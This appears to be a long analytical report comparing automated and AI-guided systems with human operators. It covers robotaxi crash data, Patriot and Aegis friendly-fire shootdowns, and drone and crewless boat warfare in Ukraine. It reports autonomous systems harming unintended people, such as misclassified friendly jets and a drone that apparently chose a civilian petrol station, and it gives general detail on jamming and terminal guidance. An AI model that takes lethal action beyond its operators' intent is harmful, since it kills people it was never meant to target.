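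Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rates were about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.1 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%, but it accounts only for chance in the count of 64, not for mistakes in judging which crashes a person would have reported.

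The advantage varied by city. Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% less often in Los Angeles and 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin their crash rate was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this figure is based on only 555,000 miles. At the average rate for the four cities, human drivers would have about two police-reported crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially.

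Waymo has since published data on 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records for the same cities, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for injury crashes that people do not report. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is much less certain because it is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, compared with about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes.

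The company's own estimates by type of crash show where the advantage is largest:

| Crashes with injuries | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian struck | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist struck | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Two vehicles, sideways contact | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

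The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind while stopped. The software does best where the outcome depends mostly on its own driving.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but the IIHS researchers found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier research by Kusano and colleagues, which found an 80% reduction over the first 7.1 million miles. All three comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo supplies, and other robotaxi companies do not publish enough data for the same comparison.

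Waymo's figures shouldn't be treated as a measure of AI against people in general. The comparisons exclude freeways, and the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). Robotaxis also carry radars and lidars that most human-driven cars lack. Most importantly, the benchmark is an average that includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Military pilots have to pass years of selection and training, so beating one is harder than cutting an ordinary driver's crash rate by four-fifths.

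### Cargo ships and civil aircraft

Ships and aircraft have operated without crews much less than cars have operated without drivers. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, which its owner intended to sail without anyone aboard, entered service in 2022 with a crew while engineers tested its automatic systems. In 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a small cargo aircraft with nobody aboard under a remote pilot's supervision. China's aviation regulator certified the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft without a pilot, in the same year. These projects show that software can handle planned journeys, but they have covered far less distance than Waymo's 271 million miles and so provide much less data for calculating an accident rate.

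### What carries over to combat

Precise control should carry over best to combat. Software that can steer a drone through a 1.5-metre opening at racing speed could probably also hit a vehicle or dodge an obstacle, once it had located either. Its advantage over human pilots may be larger in combat than in races, where nobody was jamming the pilots' radio links. But finding targets would be harder, because the racing drones looked for gates of a known shape in known places, and an enemy would camouflage its vehicles and move them. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that people can adapt to a differently shaped gate without training, which their own system could not do.

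Constant attention is useful in war too. Waymo's cars have very few single-vehicle crashes, which suggests that software rarely has the lapses that cause people to drive off the road. A ship's crew can miss a small boat at the end of a long night watch, and a tired pilot can fly into a hillside. Software that avoided such errors would save vehicles and might notice some attacks sooner. A crewed vehicle could get part of this benefit from automatic warnings, with a person still in control.

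A safe record in traffic is weak evidence of how software would handle an attack. Other road users nearly always want to avoid a collision, and they mostly follow the same rules. When its software cannot interpret a situation, a robotaxi can often slow down or stop, but a fighter that flew slowly and predictably would become an easy target. More miles in traffic would narrow the confidence intervals but add little evidence about attacks, because hardly any of those miles involve someone trying to destroy the car.

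Racing is a little closer to combat than everyday transport is, since a driver gains from a rival's mistakes. Auto.cz reports that AI-operated cars still leave cautious margins around their opponents. Human drivers know that the software will give way rather than risk contact, so they can take the best line through a corner. Engineers could make the cars more aggressive, but they would have to do it without causing more crashes. The autonomous racing drone Swift lost four races by colliding with an opponent.

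## Automatic air defences in service

A few automatic weapons have been in service for decades. Navies and armies let software make some firing decisions because an incoming missile may arrive before a crew can identify it. In 2003 one of these weapons, the Patriot, mistakenly shot down two crewed aircraft.

### How much warning a ship gets

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar. If the radar is *h*₁ metres above the sea and the missile *h*₂ metres, the missile comes into view at a distance, in kilometres, of roughly

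*d* = 4.1(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

A ship's radar 15 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile then takes 83 seconds to reach the ship at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, or 28 seconds at 900 m/s.

The ship's own interceptors also take time to reach the missile. Suppose they fly at 900 m/s, the same speed as the missile. If the crew take 20 seconds to fire one, it meets the missile 3.5 kilometres from the ship, and if it misses, the missile reaches the ship four seconds later. If software fires after two seconds, the first interceptor meets the missile 11.6 kilometres out. If it misses, the software can take two more seconds to check the result and then fire a second interceptor, which meets the missile 4.9 kilometres out. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, the second shot raises the chance of stopping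 the missile from 70% to 91%.

A higher radar can give even more warning. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 230 kilometres away, more than four minutes before impact, if its radar could distinguish the missile from the waves. A fleet slowed by human decisions could recover much of the lost time this way, as long as its radar aircraft survived.

### One engagement by Phalanx

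Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that shoots at anything that gets past a ship's other defences. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea*, according to the Navy's *MK 15* (2021).

A radar searches constantly for new objects. When it detects one, software tracks the object and compares its movement with a library of threats. If the movement matches one, the gun fires 75 rounds a second. A second radar follows the bullets, and the software adjusts the gun to bring them closer to the target. The software then assesses whether the gun has destroyed the target.

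The corrections matter because the target is small. An aiming error of a twentieth of a degree puts the bullets 1.3 metres off at a range of 1.5 kilometres, enough to miss a missile less than half a metre wide. A human gunner could see roughly where his shots were going but could not measure the error and correct it many times in a few seconds.

The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reports that Phalanx starts tracking threats about two miles out. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that distance in 11 seconds, about as long as a surprised pilot needs to react to a collision course. At 900 m/s, it takes less than four seconds.

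The radars measure positions, and fixed rules use these to determine whether to fire and where to aim, so these systems don't need software that learns. Such rules suit the task because a sea-skimming missile flies fast, low and straight at the ship, which few harmless objects do.

Phalanx is limited by its magazine, which holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of fire. If each missile took three seconds of fire, the gun would be empty after about seven missiles. In Hughes's salvo equation, Phalanx increases the number of missiles a ship can stop, but a large enough salvo would still get through.

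According to *Last line of defense*, from the manufacturer, RTX, people can also fire Phalanx manually, and the current version has control stations where operators can look at a target before engaging it. That helps against a small boat or a helicopter. With a fast missile, the crew would hardly have time to veto a shot, so their main decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode beforehand.

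### What the operators of Aegis and Patriot can veto

Aegis and Patriot shoot much farther than Phalanx, at targets that are harder to identify. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar to several kinds of weapon. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill" and able to track more than 100 targets.

Crews control much of a warship's automation through rules that the Navy calls doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the Navy's combat-system manuals, describes how people enter doctrine to select and adjust the system's automatic reactions. A rule might, for example, allow automatic fire only at objects that are flying low, fast and towards the ship. The specification covers warships in general and distinguishes automatic from semi-automatic modes. In an automatic mode, people use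 much of their judgement before the attack, when they choose the rules.

Patriot, the Army's system, fires only after an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

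Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of mistakes, and fewer objects at that altitude could be confused with a missile. Patriot has to work at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

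Crews used Patriot's automatic mode anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. How many Scuds they hit is disputed. The physicist Theodore Postol told Congress that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. But the Army was very confident in the system after the war, and Hawley thinks this led it to trust the automatic mode too much.

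### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base from a mission over Iraq, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. An electronic request for identification got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did so in what they thought was self-defence.

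The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found faults with both the battery and the aircraft. The battery's software described anti-radiation missiles so broadly that a descending Tornado fitted the description, because it covered models from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's identification equipment also had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not have used a second, unencrypted identification signal, because nobody had loaded the codes.

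The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their speed made the result worse, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited.

The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that software had decided to fire. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the surrounding air traffic.

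### The F/A-18

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq when Patriot missiles shot one down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official investigation. A US missile battery mistook the US Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. The operators grew more confident with each report, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

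In Hawley's account, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before any shot. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and when the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it detected the F/A-18 instead.

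The accounts differ on whether a person ordered the shot, and so on how far the software was responsible. In both, the human safeguard failed. In the official version, several people checked the classification and agreed with it, perhaps because they all saw similar faulty data. In Hawley's version, the officer did not realise that his order would remove the last human check.

### Why a rare error mattered so much

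Patriot did well at its main job, intercepting ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that it engaged all nine Iraqi missiles of this type that threatened the areas it was defending. Data from other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the ninth was probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Nine successes out of nine would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 72%.

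*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) points out that the two friendly aircraft were 18% of the 11 targets US Patriot units fired at in that campaign. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Many of those flights never came near a battery, so the error rate for exposed aircraft was higher, but probably still very low.

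The share of mistakes was high because there were few real targets. If there had been 900 Iraqi missiles and the same two errors, friendly aircraft would have made up about 0.2% of the targets. Software accurate enough for a heavy missile attack can therefore be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying and few missiles are.

A human check helps only if the person has other information and knows when to doubt the software. Hawley argues that a supervised system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is badly trained. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study of the shootdowns, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert through such long quiet periods, and they do worse if they have been trained to believe that the system is always right.

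More supervision can make these systems less effective, though. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force allowed Patriot crews to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

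In both shootdowns, a largely automatic weapon destroyed a human-piloted aircraft, but this is poor evidence that such aircraft are defenceless. The Tornado's crew were following the published procedure for returning to base, and neither aircraft was fighting the battery that shot it down. An enemy pilot who expected an attack could have stayed out of range, jammed the radar or attacked the battery first. In the same war, the crew of an American aircraft made the opposite mistake and fired on a Patriot battery that they took for an enemy one.

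### Two mistakes by Aegis cruisers

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an airliner even though their data was accurate. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and it did not answer the ship's warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and he ordered the crew to fire. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

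The airliner was climbing, but in the last half-minute before the decision to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The system had recorded the altitude correctly, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could not fully explain the mistake. The crew probably identified the airliner as an F-14 because of a military signal, possibly from another aircraft. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at the airport, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away.

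Software would probably have read the altitude correctly, but it might still have fired. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive. The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield during a battle and was heading for the ship without answering its calls. A program that treated those facts as signs of an attack could have reached the same wrong conclusion faster. Crowe was defending a captain under his own command structure, so his view that firing was the only prudent choice deserves some caution. He also stressed that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, a task it left to human judgement.

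The same problem recurred on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to poor joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and the cruiser crew's failure to challenge one another forcefully enough. It does not state how Aegis had classified the jets or which mode Aegis was in, so it is unclear from this case whether people or software made the first error.

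The same investigations found that in April 2025 the carrier *Harry S. Truman* turned sharply to evade a ballistic missile and lost an F/A-18 with faulty brakes from its hangar. The ship still had to manoeuvre despite the automatic defences around it. Admiral Jim Kilby claimed that two years of combat in the region had demonstrated the Navy's "battle effectiveness", but the announcement gives no figures for how many missiles and drones the ships stopped or missed.

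### Guns aimed by AI at small drones

Small drones are slower than missiles, so reaction time matters less and the number arriving at once matters more. A drone flying at 50 m/s takes 40 seconds to cover two kilometres, which may give one gunner time to find it, identify it and fire. If ten arrive together, the gunner has an average of four seconds for each.

Phalanx's current version can already shoot at drones without learned AI. Learned image recognition could help a gun tell a small drone from a bird, which may look similar on radar. By 2015 the best programs mislabelled fewer than 5% of images in a standard test, compared with 5.1% for people. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the test's image collection, warned against reading too much into success on one task with one set of data, and picking out a distant drone against cloud is a different task.

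Even a 1% error rate would have been disastrous for Patriot in 2003, because it would have meant errors on 410 of 41,000 flights. More errors are tolerable with a short-range gun covering an area that friendly aircraft avoid, since shooting at a bird wastes some ammunition and shooting down one's own cheap drone is a modest loss. These guns could be useful well before their software is good enough to control long-range missiles. To judge one, a buyer would need to know how many drones it shot down, how many got past it, and how often it fired at the wrong thing.

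### Defences that human-operated forces already have

The US Navy has Phalanx on its midsize and large warships, and about two dozen American allies have bought it. The Army uses a land version against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Because these human-commanded ships and bases already have automatic defences, an AI-operated ship would gain little from faster reactions in the last seconds of an attack. It might still gain from better decisions earlier in the battle, such as where to sail, which contacts to investigate and when to fire long-range missiles. Those decisions depend much more on identifying what is out there, which has been the weak point of both crews and software.

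This argument applies less to aircraft. A Phalanx weighs about six tonnes, far too much for a fighter to carry as a defence against missiles. A fighter pilot has to rely on lighter equipment, such as decoys and jammers, and on staying out of range.

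## The record of drones and crewless boats

Drones now carry out most of the attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, puts their share of battlefield strikes at 95%, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). People steer most of these drones by remote control, so the figure mainly shows how useful a cheap aircraft is when its pilot can sit somewhere safer. It does not prove that people cannot compete with machines.

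### How many drones use any autonomy

Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV (first-person-view) drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Very few drones had AI guidance at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of a total of nearly 2 million, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Breaking Defense reported that pilots steered most of the others by hand until impact.

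The share has grown since, though the estimates are poor. The Reset's *Drone Wars*, a commentary on a British politician's website, puts it at half of the drones Ukraine bought in 2025, but this figure reflects what the buyers intended rather than what units flew. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI targeting came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on drones that fly farther.

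The best known of the longer-range drones is the Hornet, an American design that can fly more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months. At that rate, Ukraine would use about 40,000 a year, which is a large number for a new weapon but little more than 1% of the three million FPVs its forces expected in 2025 (*Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, Kyiv Independent, 2025).

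The spread of fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls through a cable, gives a better idea of how many drones people still fly. They make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*. Unless some of them also carry terminal guidance, a person flies at least seven in ten of the Guard's drones all the way to the target. The National Guard may be unusual, since the Kyiv Independent has described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia.

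Even where software does some of the flying, a person has usually chosen the target. In more than a dozen interviews for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, developers, soldiers and analysts agreed that no weapon in the war yet combined navigation, detection, target selection and attack without a pilot.

Two other reports from 2026 suggest that a few drones can choose their own targets. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, claims that the Hornet can "independently select its target", even without a connection to its operator (Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026)). On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis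 of the wreckage showed the drone had picked the target itself. Wreckage can show that a drone carried software able to choose a target, but proving that the software made the choice on that flight is harder. A petrol station also cannot fight back, so the attack is evidence of the danger to civilians but weak evidence about who would win a battle.

Reliability is one reason to keep an operator. An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expects the operator to guide such a drone to the right area first and let it search only there.

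### Jamming and two ways around it

A remote pilot needs two signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back. A jammer drowns out a signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. A jammer close to the drone has a great advantage, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it, the noise arrives 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's commands.

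Small Russian jammers protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun, and larger ones cover wide areas, according to CSIS. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. A drone's link to its operator can also fail without jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal as a drone descends, and a steep dive can break a Hornet drone's connection to the Starlink satellites, as a former drone operator explains in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

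The pilot tends to lose contact with the drone in the last few seconds. At 30 metres per second, a drone crosses the final 250 metres in about eight seconds. If it held its course, it might still hit a bunker, but a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour would move about 140 metres in that time. To hit the truck, the drone would have to keep steering without the pilot.

Terminal guidance uses two programs on the drone. Once the pilot has marked a target, one program follows it from image to image and the other controls the flight. Early versions followed a patch of pixels and could lose a vehicle that drove into shadow. Newer ones recognise the vehicle as an object, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, which compares the basic method to the focus tracking in a good digital camera. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs roughly $70.

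CSIS reports that software could once recognise a target from 300 metres away, and can now do so from an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in the best conditions. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away is well outside a small jammer's range when the software takes over. Some drones also have a simpler aid that needs no AI. It holds height, speed and direction so that the drone can cross a jammed area and the pilot can take over again on the far side.

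Fibre-optic cable solves the same problem but leaves a person in control. The drone unreels a thin glass fibre that carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam and the drone is harder to detect. According to Small Wars Journal, attackers probably used such a drone against Victory Base, an American base in Iraq, so the method has apparently spread beyond Ukraine.

A 50-kilometre spool of cable used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent, while a typical radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350. For the price of one drone with that much cable, a unit could buy nearly seven radio-controlled drones, each with a $70 guidance module. Shorter cables cost less but limit the drone's range.

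The choice between cable and software helps show whether the pilot or the link is a drone's weak point. If software flew better than people, there would be little reason to pay for a cable that keeps a person in control. The National Guard's shift to cable suggests that a human pilot with a secure link is still very useful, although supply, habit and the quality of the available software may also explain it.

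Software has other advantages over cable. A radio link can reveal a pilot's position to the enemy, and most links reach only about a dozen miles, according to TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*. A drone that can find its own targets could hunt hundreds of miles away without a satellite link. Without one, a human may be unable to control a drone at that range.

### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

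The most widely quoted hit rates come from Bondar's CSIS report, which says drones with autonomous guidance succeed 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that people fly all the way to the target. She describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which is cautious, because the two ranges imply an improvement of 3.5 to eight times.

The figures come from interviews, not a published count of flights. Several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies told Bondar the figures were correct, and some of those companies sell the guidance. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his products had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%, but the results were preliminary. In the same article, Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

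Skill accounts for part of the difference. According to CSIS, FPV missions usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. The software would succeed only 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as those pilots. It is still very valuable to an army that cannot train enough experts, since soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. But these success rates do not show that an expert would be helpless against it.

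The aircraft may also have differed, because adding guidance can mean replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, which could help a human pilot too. Units might save their better drones for large, valuable targets such as tanks, which are easier to hit than a soldier on foot. A fair comparison would give the same pilots the same drones and targets, and switch the guidance on for half of the flights.

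The definition of an attempt could matter even more. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 40 of them reach a target that the pilot can see. Terminal guidance cannot help the others, which may have broken down or found nothing to attack. Pilots steering the 40 by hand hit 15 targets, while software that hits 80% of the targets pilots mark hits 32. The success rate per launch roughly doubles, from 15% to 32%, although a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 80%.

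CSIS also reports that units with guided drones often need one or two per target rather than eight or nine. These figures may simply restate the hit rates, since a unit would use an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

Reports from 2026 describe more attacks but give no reliable hit rate. Analysts counted 130 strikes by intermediate-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. If Ukraine used Hornets at the same rate in May as later that summer, about 3,300 a month, analysts counted one strike for every 25 drones. But they can count only attacks that leave visible evidence, and Hornets also hit other kinds of target, so the true success rate could be far higher.

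These attacks seem to have hurt the Russian army. In May 2026 ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* judged that Ukraine had regained the overall advantage in drones and that Russia's territorial gains were approaching zero. Axe thinks the longer-range drones may prove decisive. Their guidance is part of the reason for their success, but the Hornet also flies much farther than an FPV and costs only thousands of dollars. A remotely piloted drone with the same range, price and numbers would also have been a serious threat, at least where its link held.

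People still seem better than software at finding targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though engineers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He expected this to change. Merlin Hipp, who founded a German company that works with Ukraine, thinks the next version of his software will match the best pilots. His software identifies Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty, but that figure is the program's confidence in its own answer, which could be wrong even when the figure is high.

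Better cameras would help. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's enormous collection of combat video comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on it can tell a tank from a person but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or even from a civilian. The newspaper also watched a demonstration on a training field, in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find it. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes, but it corrected itself without the operators' help and found the car. In combat, an enemy might have shot it down in that time.

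### Spider's Web, swarms and interceptors

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia, in an operation called Spider's Web. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. DeepLearning.AI's *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that at least 13 were destroyed.

People planned the operation, chose which bases to attack, trucked the drones nearby and flew them by remote control. According to Ukraine, as reported by Dnes.bg, when some drones lost their signal, AI kept them on their planned routes and detonated their warheads when it detected the targets. Without knowing how many drones lost contact, nobody can tell how many hits were due to the software.

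The attack is also a poor test of AI against human operators because the bombers were parked and the bases did not expect an attack from nearby trucks. Surprise and cheap drones probably mattered far more than the software, which was a useful backup.

In other attacks deep inside Russia, software flies most of the route and a person takes over at the end. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, has reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Drones of this kind can follow a route of more than 1,000 points around Russian air defences and find their position by comparing camera images with stored maps. But an operator told CSIS that he works from a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, and people mainly fly the final approach by hand.

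Claims about swarms are harder to assess. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Ukraine regularly attacks with small groups of drones that coordinate with one another under a single pilot. "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer explained. Earlier in 2025, CSIS had found only small experiments and no true swarm, meaning one whose members communicate, make decisions and adapt together. Both accounts could be right, since a few drones that share a task may not meet that definition.

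The clearest benefit of such groups is that they need fewer people. An FPV team typically has three to six members, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and guards, according to Resilience Media. If a team of four could attack with three drones at once without losing accuracy, it would do the work of three teams and free eight people. The officer's remark doesn't include hit rates for the same number of drones flying separately, which are needed to judge whether coordination also makes the drones deadlier.

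Remote operators can also coordinate an attack without soldiers on the ground. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with only ground robots and FPV drones, dozens in all. The attack destroyed the positions, and some of the robots returned. Ukraine presented it as the first fully uncrewed operation, but people controlled all the machines remotely.

Interceptor drones come closest to a contest between flying machines. Ukraine uses them against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Maria Varenikova of the New York Times, whose report JL (2026) reposted, writes that the Ukrainian military began deploying interceptors flown remotely by human pilots in August 2025. Since that November, Ukrainian interceptors have also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones.

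Software could intercept Shaheds better than people can as the drones begin to dodge. Suppose a Shahed swerves with a sideways acceleration of 1 g. In a quarter of a second, roughly a quick human reaction time, it moves only 0.3 metres off its old path. In two seconds it moves 20 metres. CSIS puts the delay on some FPV links at two to three seconds. Those must be bad links, since racing pilots couldn't fly through gates with that much delay. A pilot might therefore still hit the Shahed over a good link, but would probably miss over a bad one. Software on the interceptor has no link delay, and it can correct for gusts of wind that a remote pilot cannot feel.

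In 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, announced an interceptor that automates "95% of the entire interception process" and had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region (Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*). An operator watches the targets, selects one and orders the attack. The software then launches the interceptor, guides it to the Shahed, recognises the target and locks on. The 95% is the share of the process that is automated, not the share of Shaheds destroyed, so it doesn't show whether the new interceptor works better than one with a human pilot.

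The various drones divide the work between people and software quite differently:

| Drone | Flight to the area | Choice of target | Last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV with a radio link or cable | Person | Person | Person |
| FPV with terminal guidance | Person | Person | Software |
| Lyutyi | Mostly software, on a route that people planned | People, before launch | Mainly a person |
| Basic Shahed | Software, on a preset route | People, before launch | Software, to fixed coordinates |
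| Hornet | Person by satellite link, or software if the link fails | Person, or software by Barros's account | Software |
| Interceptor tested near Kharkiv | Software | Person | Software |

None of these cases is a documented fight between an autonomous drone and a human-piloted one. The basic Shahed has no pilot and makes no choices of its own, so a remotely piloted interceptor that shoots one down has not beaten AI. Attacks with basic Shaheds in the 2026 Iran war are likewise evidence about cheap long-range weapons, not AI control.

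The closest public test of the question is still the Chinese experiment with two small uncrewed aircraft. Combat may soon provide better evidence. The Fourth Law plans sentry drones that would wait near a trench, watch the sky and launch themselves at incoming FPVs. If these drones had to fight FPVs that human pilots control through cables, which can't be jammed, the results would do much to settle the question for small drones.

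### Crewless boats

At sea, remotely piloted craft have beaten much larger crewed ships. In February and March 2024 Ukraine used Magura boats, small craft packed with explosives, to sink the Russian missile ship *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*. Operators on shore steered the boats while watching video from them.

Aircraft are vulnerable to these boats as well. The Magura V7 is about seven metres long, carries anti-aircraft missiles and can wait at sea for days. In May 2025 a human-controlled V7 shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Its operators used a cheap boat and a good missile, and were not at risk themselves.

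The boats benefit greatly from having no crew, since few sailors would volunteer to ram a warship or want to wait for days in a seven-metre boat. Their low price also matters, because a navy can afford to send more of them at once than a ship's guns can stop, as in Hughes's salvo equation. These victories did not require software to steer the boats, though it might steer them better if the Russians jammed their links.

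The US Navy has tried to go further by letting software operate its drone boats, with mixed results. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a test off California in which one boat stalled because of a software problem and another rammed its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test, a drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error.

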